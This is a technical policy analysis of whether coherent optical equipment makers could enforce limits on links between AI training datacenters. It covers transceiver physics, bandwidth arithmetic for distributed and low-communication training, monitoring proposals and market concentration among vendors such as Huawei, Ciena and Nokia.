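# Coherent optical equipment makers as a control point for links between AI datacenters

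## What connects two AI sites, and why might a government want to control it?

The largest AI models train on many thousands of specialized chips in datacenters. Optical fiber now joins some of these datacenters so that chips many kilometers apart can work on one job. The equipment and fiber that carry traffic between datacenters is called datacenter interconnect. Beyond short distances, it depends on coherent transceivers, which encode data in the amplitude, phase and polarization of laser light, and on line systems, the amplifiers, filters and switches that keep the light usable along the way. A small number of companies make this equipment.

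Governments that want to limit the computing power behind a single AI model might therefore try to work through those companies. Export controls, licenses for buyers, or reporting functions inside the equipment could in principle limit the links between AI sites, or at least reveal where they are. An AI site here means one datacenter or campus that houses AI chips and counts as one facility under a computing rule. No published proposal appears to take this approach, so the arguments for and against it are largely inferred from related work.

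Such links already exist at quite different lengths. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, describes Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha that are about 15 miles apart, another site about 50 miles away, and a program to equip sites in the region with high-bandwidth fiber. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, mentions in *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* an NVIDIA test that trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two datacenters 1,000 km apart.

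### From one router to the other

When a router in site A has data for site B, 1,000 km away, it sends the bits as electrical pulses to a coherent transceiver. A chip in the transceiver, the coherent DSP (digital signal processor), adds redundant bits that let the far end repair errors, then groups all the bits into symbols, each of which is one state of the light. In a common format, 16QAM, the DSP encodes four bits by picking one of 16 combinations of amplitude and phase. It does this separately for each of two polarizations, which are light waves that vibrate at right angles to each other in the same fiber. One symbol therefore carries eight bits, and 100 billion symbols a second carry 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s). Real devices send more symbols per second than this because they must also carry the redundant bits. Nokia's *Coherent Digital Signal Processors*, a product page, lists a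 maximum of 135 billion symbols a second for the company's 800 Gb/s chip.

Converters turn the DSP's output into voltages, which drive a modulator that varies the amplitude and phase of a steady laser beam. The laser's wavelength defines a channel, which carries one data stream. A multiplexer combines that channel with dozens of others on a single strand of fiber.

Glass scatters and absorbs light, so a signal in ordinary telecom fiber loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometer, which leaves roughly one-fortieth of its power after 80 km. Without amplifiers, a channel that started at one milliwatt would deliver about one photon every three and a half hours over the full 1,000 km. Operators therefore put an amplifier about every 80 km. Each amplifier boosts all the channels in its band at once, without converting the light to electrical signals, and adds a little noise. Where routes branch, a wavelength-selective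 switch steers individual channels onto different fibers. A channel that crosses a telecom operator's network will often pass through several of these switches, though a private point-to-point link can work without any.

At site B, a demultiplexer separates the channels again. The receiver mixes the faint arriving light with light from its own laser, which is tuned to almost the same wavelength, and photodiodes turn the mixture into electrical signals that preserve both amplitude and phase. Fast converters digitize these signals. A second DSP then separates the polarizations, tracks the drift between the two lasers, removes the distortion added by the fiber and corrects the remaining errors. The bit reaches the second router about five milliseconds after it left the first.

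Only the two transceivers handle bits. The equipment between them handles light regardless of what it encodes, so a control scheme could determine whether a link has amplifiers but could not use them to distinguish AI training from video calls.

### Why distance calls for coherent detection

A direct-detection transceiver is simpler than a coherent one. It varies only the brightness of the light and reads it with a photodiode, without mixing in light from a second laser. It is the usual choice inside datacenters, where links run up to about 10 km.

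Its weakness is chromatic dispersion. Slightly different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds, so a short pulse spreads. With textbook values for fiber, a signal of 135 billion symbols a second smears each symbol across about 200 of its neighbors after 80 km and about 2,500 after 1,000 km. The effect on the light's electric field is entirely reversible. Dispersion multiplies the signal's component at each frequency f by exp(−iθf²), where θ is proportional to distance. This shifts the phase without changing the strength, so a DSP that has the full field can apply the opposite shift and recover the signal. *Advanced Digital Signal Processing Techniques for High-Speed Optical Communications Links* (2019) reports almost no penalty for doing so.

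A photodiode alone measures brightness and discards phase. After dispersion in the fiber, its response to small signals therefore follows cos(θf²), which falls to zero at certain frequencies f, and later processing cannot restore the lost components. After 80 km the first zero is near 7 gigahertz, well inside the tens of gigahertz that a fast signal occupies, so software can compensate only in part. An engineer can instead cancel dispersion optically with a special fiber or a grating, but this adds loss and some delay and makes the link less flexible, as *Advanced Digital Signal Processing Techniques for High-Speed Optical Communications Links* also explains.

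Coherent detection also improves tolerance to noise by up to 20 decibels (a factor of 100) because it mixes a weak signal with a strong local laser, according to *Spectrally and Power Efficient Optical Communication Systems* (2018). It fits more data into the same spectrum, too. A direct-detection link with four amplitude levels carries about one bit per second per hertz, while the comparable coherent format carries eight.

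The drawback of coherent transceivers is their higher price, which *Wireless Terahertz System Architectures for Networks Beyond 5G* (2018) attributes to their very fast converters and signal processing. Those parts also consume power. Coherent optics have therefore never been the automatic choice at datacenter distances. *Data Center Interconnects at 400G and Beyond* (2018) concluded that the choice depends on the availability and cost of unlit fiber, since a company with plenty of spare strands can use cheaper transceivers and more fiber. Researchers also keep trying to narrow the gap between simpler receivers and coherent ones. *SSBI-Free Direct Detection via Phase Diverse of Residual Optical Carrier* (2026) reports 400 Gb/s over 100 km in simulation, using a receiver with no laser of its own. None of this threatens coherent optics on a 1,000 km route, but they are less clearly necessary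 between sites 15 or 50 miles apart.

Coherent transceivers are either embedded or pluggable. Vendors build embedded transceivers into their own transport equipment and tune them for distance and capacity. Pluggable transceivers fit into a socket on a router or switch, and buyers can often mix brands. Pluggables labeled 400ZR and 800ZR carry 400 and 800 Gb/s, and ZR+ versions reach further. In a recent generation listed by Cignal AI, a market research firm, embedded devices reach 1,200 Gb/s and pluggables reach 800 Gb/s. Cignal AI also reports more shipments of pluggable modules than embedded ones.

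The two forms used to serve different distances, but that division is fading. Cignal AI describes 800ZR+ as the first pluggable with a DSP designed specifically for long-haul routes, and expects its successor, due in 2027 or 2028, to handle all but the most demanding of those routes. This trend is awkward for a regulator because the part that makes a long link possible is increasingly in a module that a technician can carry in one hand, rather than in a large piece of transport equipment as before.

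### One fiber pair, counted

A pair of fibers, one for each direction, with 64 channels of 800 Gb/s carries 64 × 800 Gb/s = 51.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) each way. A transceiver both sends and receives, so each channel needs one at each end, for a total of 128. On a 1,000 km route, amplifiers at 12 intermediate sites, about 80 km apart, divide the fiber into 13 spans.

Epoch AI uses the same two figures, 64 channels and 800 Gb/s, but as separate assumptions about standard products; they do not describe a tested system. The combination is in fact a little ambitious. At eight bits per symbol, an 800 Gb/s channel occupies at least 100 gigahertz of spectrum, so 64 of them need at least 6.4 terahertz, and the band in which standard amplifiers work is a little under 5 terahertz wide. A builder who wanted all 64 channels on one pair would probably add a second band with its own amplifiers. On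 that assumption the counts are:

| Equipment for one fiber pair, 64 channels | 80 km route | 1,000 km route |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent transceivers | 128 | 128 |
| Multiplexing terminals | 2 | 2 |
| Intermediate amplifier sites | 0 | 12 |
| Amplifiers at those sites (two directions, two bands) | 0 | 48 |

Transceivers are the most useful component to count because they limit how much data can leave a site over coherent links. A site with n coherent transceivers of 800 Gb/s can send at most n × 800 Gb/s over those links, whatever the operator does with the rest of the network. Amplifier sites are harder to move or hide, since each needs a building or cabinet and a power supply, but they exist only on long routes. Google's Iowa and Nebraska sites are close enough together to need few or none.

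A link's capacity also doesn't reveal how it is used. Nokia advertises its 800 Gb/s DSP as programmable from 200 to 800 Gb/s, so an installed device may be set below its maximum rate, and a channel at full rate may carry model updates, backup copies or customers' requests. Line systems routinely measure the power and wavelength of each channel without looking at the data. Those measurements can show how many channels are lit, but not what they are used for.

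### Why limit the links at all?

Several proposals for international agreements on AI would restrict the computing power used for training. For example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and verifying compliance by locating AI chips and monitoring their use. A per-site compute cap would instead set a legal limit on the AI computing capacity that one site may hold. This is less precise, but inspectors can count the chips in a building more easily than they can reconstruct what the chips did. The cap would limit training indirectly, and only while each training run stays inside one site.

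The mathematics of training doesn't require all the computing to be at one site. In data-parallel training, every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Each site computes a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the model's parameters, and the sites then average their gradients and apply the result. If the exchange is fast enough, the outcome matches that of a single large cluster. Epoch AI estimated that communication would lengthen a hypothetical training run across 23 sites on a 4,800 km network by at most 5 percent. On those figures, if a government capped the size of each site, 23 linked sites could still do the work of one site about 22 times as large as the cap allows, so the cap would barely limit the size of the model. The design exists only on paper, and the analysis also predicts that companies will prefer single large campuses as long as they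 can get the power, but a per-site cap would rule those campuses out.

Published work on limiting links mostly looks at connections within a datacenter rather than between sites. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, trace the idea to a 2024 paper by Kulp and colleagues, who proposed that manufacturers sell AI chips in a "fixed set", a small group with fast connections to one another and no easy way to join a larger cluster. The most detailed version is in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), which proposes dividing a datacenter into pods of perhaps 128 chips and throttling the connections between pods. Inspectors and cameras would confirm that nobody had changed the wiring.

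Their reasoning is that training a model across pods requires far more communication than running it for users (inference). Pods that train together must exchange gradients as large as the model, while a pod that answers text requests only needs to receive and send text. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released in 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimate 131 gigabytes per second for training and 85 kilobytes per second for inference, a gap of about 1.5 million to one. They then allow for a 10,000-fold saving from low-communication training, in which sites work alone for many steps between exchanges and compress what they send. This saving narrows the gap but doesn't close it, and they suggest, as an illustration, a cap of one megabit per second.

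Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the principle on two machines with four chips between them. Ordinary training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference moved about 10 kilobytes per second. A low-communication training run still produced bursts that the monitor easily detected. The result supports the distinction between training and inference, but only at very small scale. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the operator could falsify the monitor, which is software on the operator's own machines, and that some newer ways of improving a model, including reinforcement learning, consist largely of inference and might stay under a bandwidth limit.

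Makers of coherent optics could not enforce a cap as low as the suggested one megabit per second. A single 800 Gb/s channel carries 800,000 times that much, and even ordinary internet service exceeds it without a dedicated coherent link at the site. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that low-communication methods often cut synchronization between copies of a model by as much as a factor of 500, potentially enough to train over typical internet connections. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) judges that caps on the bandwidth of AI sites would likely be ineffective. A control on optics would have to aim more narrowly at synchronous training, in which all sites exchange updates at every step. In Epoch AI's example, this takes thousands of terabits per second. Such a control might block the most efficient way of joining sites but leave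 developers with slower or less proven ones.

The proposals assign enforcement to chipmakers and datacenter operators. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would have manufacturers build bandwidth limits into chips, or have datacenters install low-throughput cables and submit to certification. It also lists critical supplies to monitor, but the "key optics and laser systems" on that list are for the machines that print chips, not for telecom networks. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook treats fixed sets and bandwidth bottlenecks as conditions on the export of AI chips. Scher and Thiergart come closest to giving network suppliers a role, because they want the supply chain for interconnect equipment monitored to guard against tampering with the approved slow cables inside a datacenter. None of these works gives the makers of coherent transceivers or line systems a part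 in enforcement.

Some proposals would monitor or limit traffic at the boundary of a site or cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic in and out of an AI cluster as evidence of what its chips did. A 2024 proposal by Greenblatt would cap uploads from an entire datacenter so that a thief could not copy a model's weights in a reasonable time, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that Anthropic's security measures already include such limits. An operator installs these controls, and an outsider may check them. Working through the vendor would also let a government act before the equipment reaches the site, without access to the building. But it would affect a lot of traffic unrelated to training, because cloud and telecom companies buy the same transceivers.

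### Four tests for a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a stage of supply with few providers and no ready substitute, so whoever governs the providers can deny access or set conditions on it. AI chips are the usual example. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, gives four reasons why computing power can be governed: large-scale use can be detected, sellers can exclude buyers, the quantity can be measured, and the supply chain is concentrated. For optical equipment, these reasons suggest testing whether there are few suppliers, whether buyers lack a ready substitute, whether the equipment can be traced, and whether cooperating governments can control the suppliers.

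The number of suppliers varies by layer of the supply chain. Many brands may sell pluggables that contain DSPs from a handful of designers, and lasers, amplifiers and wavelength switches each have their own makers. Concentration at any one of these layers is enough to create a control point if the firms that buy from it have no alternative.

A developer denied coherent transceivers by one maker could buy them from a rival. Between nearby sites, it might instead use direct detection and more fiber. On any route, it might lease channels from a telecom operator that already owns the equipment, and so never appear as a buyer of coherent optics. Denying sales constrains the developer only if these alternatives are scarce, slow to arrange, or also controllable.

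Traceability is a regulator's ability to learn who holds a device, where it is and what it connects. The number of devices makes this harder. Cignal AI forecasts shipments of more than 200,000 ports of the 800ZR family in 2026, enough to fill some 1,500 fiber pairs like the one above. AI chips also ship in large numbers, but a regulator can infer much more about an owner's purpose from a cluster of chips than from a box of transceivers.

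A supplier is within legal and political reach if a cooperating government can compel it through its headquarters, its factories or its dependence on foreign parts. Chinese vendors such as Huawei make the whole range of this equipment, so which suppliers a coalition can reach depends partly on whether China is a member.

The importance of each test depends on the kind of control. A ban on sales fails if buyers can find another supplier or technology, no matter how well regulators can trace the banned product. A reporting rule depends far more on traceability, but it can still yield useful information when some equipment goes unreported.

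## How much equipment does a training run across sites need?

A control on optical equipment has something to work with only if a forbidden training run needs enough of it to notice or withhold. For data-parallel training, one formula gives the bandwidth:

bandwidth = parameters × bytes per value × 8 / time allowed per exchange

The gradient holds one value for each parameter, the factor of 8 converts bytes to bits, and the time is how long the developer gives the sites to swap gradients. With two sites, each sends its whole gradient to the other, so the result is the rate in each direction.

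For a model with one trillion parameters and gradients of 2 bytes per value, each exchange moves 10¹² × 2 × 8 bits, or 16 terabits, each way. If a training step lasts 10 seconds and the traffic spreads evenly over it, the link carries 1.6 Tb/s each way. That requires two 800 Gb/s channels and four transceivers, two at each end. Sarbakysh and Moskvin make a similar calculation for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and their inputs give about 1.1 Tb/s each way.

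Four transceivers is a low estimate. The chips produce their gradients only in the later part of each step, and in strictly synchronous training they cannot start the next step until they receive the averaged gradients. A developer might therefore allow one second for the exchange, which would require 16 Tb/s, or 20 channels and 40 transceivers. Sites that instead exchange once every 100 ten-second steps send 16 terabits every 1,000 seconds, an average of 16 Gb/s, or 2 percent of one channel's capacity.

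Forty pluggable modules would fit in a shoebox without their packaging. Cignal AI forecast more than 200,000 ports of the 800ZR class for 2026, so 40 ports would be about one in 5,000 of that total, and four would be about one in 50,000.

### What would change the count

The number of transceivers is proportional to most of the formula's inputs. Using four-byte gradients doubles the number, and using one-byte gradients halves it. A model with ten trillion parameters needs 400 transceivers, compared with 40 for a model with one trillion. Adding sites also adds links. If the sites form a ring and pass data to their neighbors, every link carries roughly the whole gradient in each direction, so ten sites would need about 400 transceivers for the trillion-parameter model. The formula doesn't apply if a developer puts different layers of the model at different sites, because the sites then exchange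 intermediate results instead of gradients.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation by a Google team that serves as a check on this arithmetic. The team calculated the bandwidth two datacenters would need to train a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps. Ordinary data-parallel training needed 104 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 90 percent of the time, while the formula gives 80 Gb/s. Scaled up to a trillion parameters, the simulated figure is about 21 Tb/s, which takes 52 transceivers rather than the formula's 40.

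At the top of the range, Epoch AI's hypothetical run across 23 sites would need about 345,000 transceivers, well over the forecast for all 800ZR-class shipments in 2026. The run trains a model with 72 trillion parameters, so each exchange moves about 1.15 petabits (1,150 terabits). Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for this, or 5 percent of a step that lasts about 5 seconds. Each of the ring's 23 links then needs 6 petabits per second, which Epoch AI translates into 120 fiber pairs. That takes about 15,000 transceivers per link.

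Price would not stop such a buyer. Epoch AI's $410 million estimate for the network covers $290 million of fiber and $120 million of switches. If coherent transceivers cost $10,000 each, a price assumed only to give a sense of scale, they would add about $3.5 billion, compared with the roughly $150 billion Epoch AI allows for the racks of AI chips. But a regulator watching the order books would almost certainly notice an order that large, while an order for 40 transceivers would look like any regional operator's upgrade.

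Distance affects how long chips wait for data more than how much equipment the link needs. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (Papavasileiou, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) simulated synchronous training of models with 13 and 175 billion parameters on up to 8,192 chips, split between two datacenters. Its authors work at Corning, which makes optical fiber. In most of the simulated runs, the link ran at 800 Gb/s, the capacity of a single channel. With NVIDIA's H100 chips, training the larger model over 1,000 km of standard fiber took about 26 times as long as over 0.3 km. With the older A100, it took about four times as long, because the slower chips give data more time to travel while they compute.

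More transceivers would not have helped much. When the Corning team doubled the link rate in a smaller configuration, the share of time spent computing improved by at most 0.66 percent. Training software usually sends gradients in pieces of 1 to 100 megabytes. At 800 Gb/s, even a 100-megabyte piece takes one millisecond to send, but light takes five milliseconds to cover 1,000 km, so most of the time the chips spend waiting is due to distance.

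Epoch AI finds a far milder effect over a much longer network because it assumes one large exchange per training step. Each step lasts several seconds, so a propagation delay of 24 milliseconds hardly matters. Its result differs from that of the Corning simulation more because of assumptions about software than because of physics. NVIDIA's test over 1,000 km suggests that engineers can avoid the simulation's worst case, though doing so probably takes effort. Papavasileiou and colleagues conclude that the best distance between two clusters is 10 to 100 km. That weakens the control, since a developer who follows this advice will build where coherent optics are least necessary.

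### Exchanging less often

Low-communication training increases the time allowed per exchange in the formula. In DiLoCo, each site starts from the same copy of the model and trains alone on its own data for a set number of steps, often tens to hundreds. It then calculates how much each parameter has changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes, and a separate optimizer, which carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, applies the average to the shared model. Each site then starts again from the updated model.

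This divides the total traffic by the number of steps each site takes alone, but the peak stays the same because each site still sends a full set of values at once. A variant called Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments and exchanges them on different steps, while the chips keep computing. Developers can also compress the values. Douillard and colleagues cut them from 16 bits to 4, and the model's error on held-out data rose by 0.09 percent. With 2 bits it rose by 32 percent, so this simple kind of compression seems to have a limit.

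In the trillion-parameter example, one 800 Gb/s channel, with two transceivers in total, could complete an exchange in 20 seconds. If the sites trained separately for 1,000 seconds between exchanges, they would lose 2 percent of their time. If they exchanged 4-bit values and spread the traffic evenly, they would average 4 Gb/s. That is less than the 10 Gb/s that Epoch AI takes as the speed of an enterprise internet connection, so the two sites might need no coherent equipment of their own.

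However, the method is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training, and it can produce a worse model for the same compute. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that splitting a run over eight nodes instead of one hurts the model as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation to 10,000 nodes gives a sixfold penalty. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) reports that DiLoCo can beat data-parallel training when there are few workers, but that at equal compute its results worsen as the number of workers, or the number of steps each takes on its own, grows.

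Google's newer results are better. Douillard and colleagues trained models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters with eight groups of chips that exchanged each fragment once every 24 steps. At 9 billion parameters, the model averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on vision benchmarks, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for the conventionally trained model. The 5-billion-parameter model did somewhat worse on vision, scoring 47.2 against 49.3 for conventional training. In the two-datacenter simulation, the bandwidth needed for 90 percent utilization fell from 104 Gb/s to 1.7 Gb/s, or 0.43 Gb/s with 4-bit values. Both of the lower rates would fit in one channel even if multiplied by 200 for a trillion parameters.

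The same team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread over the Midwest, the South, the West and the Great Plains of the United States. Training was about as fast as with the same method inside one datacenter. Ordinary data-parallel training over the same connections was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the comparison somewhat contrived, because a serious project would reserve bandwidth in advance. But the lack of reserved bandwidth makes the comparison relevant to a regulator, because a developer who couldn't get the bandwidth would be in a similar position.

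Other groups have had less success. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a DiLoCo run across three supercomputers with different hardware and queues. After 20,000 steps, the model had a perplexity of 34.7, against 28.2 for a run at a single site (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Communication took only 6 percent of the time when the sites exchanged updates every 1,000 steps. The model was small and the project was a proof of concept. The paper calls the present value of such training "operational rather than competitive".

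*SPICE* (2026) tests another way to reduce traffic between sites, which is to exchange only some of the parameters each time. Training with this method barely slowed when bandwidth fell from 10 Gb/s to 1 Gb/s, while methods that send all the parameters did slow down. The experimenters imposed these limits in software and added no delay or link failures, so conditions on real long-distance links would be harsher.

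None of these measurements comes near a trillion parameters. Google's largest quality comparison used a model more than 100 times smaller, and Epoch AI found that the largest runs over the internet had used about 1,000 times less computing than the leading models of late 2025. But the penalty grows with the number of sites, and a developer evading a per-site compute cap might need only a few large sites. The evidence suggests a modest loss for that developer, which slightly more computing could make up. A very tight cap that forced a run onto hundreds of sites would make the penalty more of an obstacle.

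Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and learns from their scores, needs even less exchange of gradients between sites. One site can do the learning while others generate answers, so the main traffic is the updated model sent to the generating sites. *TensorHub* (2026) measured this setup between two datacenters. Each generating chip waited 7.8 seconds for new weights in a 68-second step. A better transfer scheme cut the wait to 2.5 seconds for the first two chips and hid most of the delay for the rest. Sending a trillion 2-byte weights every 68 seconds takes about 235 Gb/s in one direction, less than a third of a channel. Developers can lower this bandwidth requirement by training asynchronously, since the generating chips may then use a model several steps out of date.

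### What a traffic limit can catch

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) supervised Sarbakysh and Moskvin's tests. MIRI is a nonprofit whose researchers have proposed an international halt to developing superhuman AI. The tests used two machines with two A100 chips each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. Software on each machine reported its traffic every 15 seconds.

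Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, first in the ordinary way and then with DiLoCo, with each machine training alone for 500 steps between exchanges. DiLoCo cut total traffic between the machines from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The remaining traffic came in bursts of 0.15 to 0.20 gigabytes per second, far above the proposed alarm threshold of 1 megabyte per second. A second alarm would go off if more than 2 gigabytes crossed the link in any hour, because an evader could otherwise time the bursts to fall between readings.

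The margin was thinner for permitted uses. Image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model onto the chips exceeded the limit, so a working scheme would need exceptions. A hard cap of 1 megabyte per second is still severe, because one uncompressed exchange for a trillion-parameter model would take 23 days at that rate.

None of this traffic would stand out on a coherent link. The DiLoCo bursts reach at most 1.6 Gb/s, or 0.2 percent of one 800 Gb/s channel, and the ordinary training run averaged 2 to 3 percent of a channel. A regulator could not tell from the number of transceivers a site owns whether it carries traffic on this scale.

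MIRI ran into a related problem when defining the clusters its proposed agreement would cover, and *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains the change it made. The original text required owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the total bandwidth between their machines exceeded 25 Gbit/s, or if their owner had networked them to work together. MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s because it is slower than the links in AI hardware but faster than almost any internet connection outside a datacenter.

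That left an opening for an evader to gather thousands of chips in small nodes, each under the registration limit, and train across them over slow connections. The agreement already prohibited this, but if inspectors found one node, its owner could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The once-per-100-steps example, at 16 Gb/s, would also fall below the bandwidth criterion.

MIRI responded by keeping the 25 Gbit/s figure and adding a memory threshold. A cluster now also needs registration if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, the amount on 16 H100s. Previously, an evader could have filled a node with chips that had a lot of memory relative to their computing power. Memory matters because every node in data-parallel training has to hold a full copy of the model, and a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each take 2,000 gigabytes, not counting the working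 data that training adds. According to MIRI, the new threshold nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces the evader to use five times as many nodes, creating tens of thousands of places that a technician might visit and report.

Those estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates published experiments to untested scales. Even so, it is significant that MIRI tightened its rule on chips instead of its rule on links, given that low-communication training could evade its bandwidth criterion. Scher and Thiergart reasoned similarly in 2024 when they recommended that inspectors track chips, not datacenters, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one.

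### Why companies build much larger links

Few developers who can afford the chips would build only the minimum, because idle chips waste far more money than spare optical capacity. At the same assumed price of $10,000 per transceiver, going from four to 40 costs another $360,000, about an eighth of Epoch AI's figure for the price of a single rack of 72 NVIDIA chips.

An average rate also understates the traffic a real link must handle. Scazzariello, Rotman and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at NVIDIA, write in *Avoiding Cross-Datacenter Collective Congestion via Disaggregated Buffering* that training on tens of thousands of chips now spans several datacenters. When a burst of data from a distant site meets local traffic at its destination, the signal to slow down takes milliseconds to reach the sender, and the network drops data in the meantime. In their tests, extra buffers at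 the receiving end shortened training steps by up to 14 percent. Spare link capacity can't resolve all congestion of this kind, but a link sized for the average rate leaves no room to recover from it.

Large links also give a developer more choice of training methods. Epoch AI notes that a single campus can run any method, while a scattered network rules out those that communicate heavily. The more capacity a company installs between its sites, the less it depends on today's algorithms remaining the right choice.

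Companies want several sites mainly to get enough electricity. Epoch AI projects that training clusters will reach 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade, but the most spare capacity it found at a US gas plant was about 800 megawatts. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months. Utilities also hesitate to build lines for one enormous customer that might go bankrupt. They prefer smaller loads in different regions because they could find another buyer if a customer failed.

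Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby datacenter buildings. Microsoft's plans go further and include a dedicated network meant to support large-scale training across widely separated regions. By late 2025, Epoch AI was reporting that Microsoft, Google and others were building interconnected gigawatt-scale datacenters. Meta is among the early volume buyers of 800 Gb/s pluggables, which Cignal AI expects Cisco, Ciena and Nokia to supply.

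The companies' public descriptions are vaguer about the capacity of these links than about their purpose, but shipments give an idea of the total. If 200,000 ports of 800 Gb/s went into service in pairs, they would add 80 petabits per second in each direction, 5,000 times the 16 Tb/s of the worked example. Much of that capacity will carry ordinary cloud traffic. A reporting threshold of, for example, several thousand transceivers per pair of sites would cover the largest AI networks but miss a 40-transceiver link. Lowering the threshold to 40 would also cover ordinary telecom and cloud customers everywhere.

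### Older and simpler equipment

A developer who couldn't buy 800 Gb/s transceivers could use slower ones. Cignal AI lists earlier coherent generations with top speeds of 100 to 200 Gb/s and, for pluggables, 400 Gb/s. For two sites and a trillion-parameter model with 2-byte gradients, the number of transceivers at both ends would be:

| Exchange | Rate each way | 100 Gb/s units | 400 Gb/s units | 800 Gb/s units |
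|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within one second | 16 Tb/s | 320 | 80 | 40 |
| Spread over a 10-second step | 1.6 Tb/s | 32 | 8 | 4 |
| Once per 100 steps, spread evenly | 16 Gb/s | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Older units take more space and power per bit, and 160 channels of 100 Gb/s would fill about two fiber pairs at the usual spacing. But a channel that carries fewer bits per symbol tolerates more noise, so 100 Gb/s equipment can cover routes that might be too long for an 800 Gb/s pluggable. A control that covered only the newest generation would therefore raise the cost of a link for a trillion-parameter model without preventing it. The control would matter more for something like Epoch AI's 6-petabit links, each of which would need 120,000 transceivers at 100 Gb/s. In either case, equipment already installed adds to the supply.

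Direct detection can replace coherent optics on routes up to about 10 km. The 16 Tb/s link would need 80 modules of 400 Gb/s each and at most 40 fiber pairs, a third as many pairs as in Epoch AI's hypothetical cable. Two capped sites on opposite sides of a town could therefore train together, synchronizing at every step, without any coherent optics.

Between roughly 10 and 100 km, direct detection gets harder but remains possible. The smearing caused by dispersion grows with the square of the symbol rate, so engineers can extend a link's reach by running each channel more slowly and using more channels. Direct-detection channels of 10 Gb/s can cover about 80 km without dispersion compensation. Before coherent equipment arrived around 2010, telecom operators ran them over far longer routes by adding amplifiers and special fiber that undid the dispersion. Reaching 16 Tb/s would take 1,600 such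 channels, which nobody would choose to build over 1,000 km, but the low-communication run would need only two.

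## Who makes the equipment, and at which layer is supply most concentrated?

A control on optical equipment would have to apply to a supply chain with several layers. Foundries manufacture coherent digital signal processors (DSPs) for the firms that design them. Module makers combine a DSP with a laser and a modulator to make a transceiver. Equipment makers sell complete transport systems, with transceivers, amplifiers and wavelength switches, to cloud companies and telecom operators. The largest companies work at several of these layers. Some layers have few suppliers, but buyers still have a ready substitute.

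### Complete systems

Huawei and ZTE of China, Ciena of the United States and Nokia of Finland together earned more than 80 percent of the revenue from optical transport systems in the four quarters to March 2026, according to Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Equipment Market Forecast to Grow 16 Percent in 2026* (2026). Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Market Grew to $16 Billion in 2025* (2026) ranks the same four highest for 2025, with Huawei first and Cisco of the United States fifth. Dell'Oro is a market research firm whose public summaries give rankings but few exact shares.

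Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of companies' percentage shares. Four companies that split 80 percent of a market evenly would score 4 × 20² = 1,600, and an uneven split would score more. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so the market for complete systems is close to or over that line.

A coalition without China would have no direct authority over two of the four, including the largest. Huawei leads in optical transport wherever governments allow it to compete, as TelecomTV reports in *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector*. Even with sales into China excluded, Huawei ranks second to Ciena in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell'Oro* (2025), which lists the two with Nokia, Infinera and Fujitsu as a group holding around 80 percent of the market. That figure is secondhand and probably predates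 Nokia's purchase of Infinera, since it counts the two separately.

In datacenter interconnect, the sales leaders in 2025 were Ciena, Nokia and Cisco, and Dell'Oro Group found that much of the revenue came from North America. No Chinese company is among the three, probably because American cloud companies do most of the buying and US restrictions keep Huawei and ZTE out of American networks. The ranking is therefore a much better guide to who supplies today's builders than to who could supply a developer in a country that welcomes Chinese equipment.

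For the four quarters to June 2026, Dell'Oro Group's *Optical Transport Equipment Market Grew 15 Percent Year-over-Year in 2Q 2026* (2026) names Huawei, Ciena, Nokia and "Cisco (Acacia)" as the top four, with Cisco replacing ZTE from the earlier list. Acacia is Cisco's coherent optics business, so the later ranking appears to count pluggables as well as systems, while the earlier one covered only systems. ZTE may therefore not have lost ground in systems. Spending in China also fell steeply in the second quarter, which Dell'Oro attributes to a shift from telecom to computing infrastructure.

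If the leading makers refused a buyer, it could try a smaller company. Adtran of the United States, Smartoptics of Norway and 1Finity, Fujitsu's network equipment business in Japan, gained some market share in the first nine months of 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. But major vendors have begun taking orders for delivery in 2028, according to TelecomTV's *What's up with… Optical growth, Scaleway, du* (2026), so the buyer might wait more than a year for another company's equipment.

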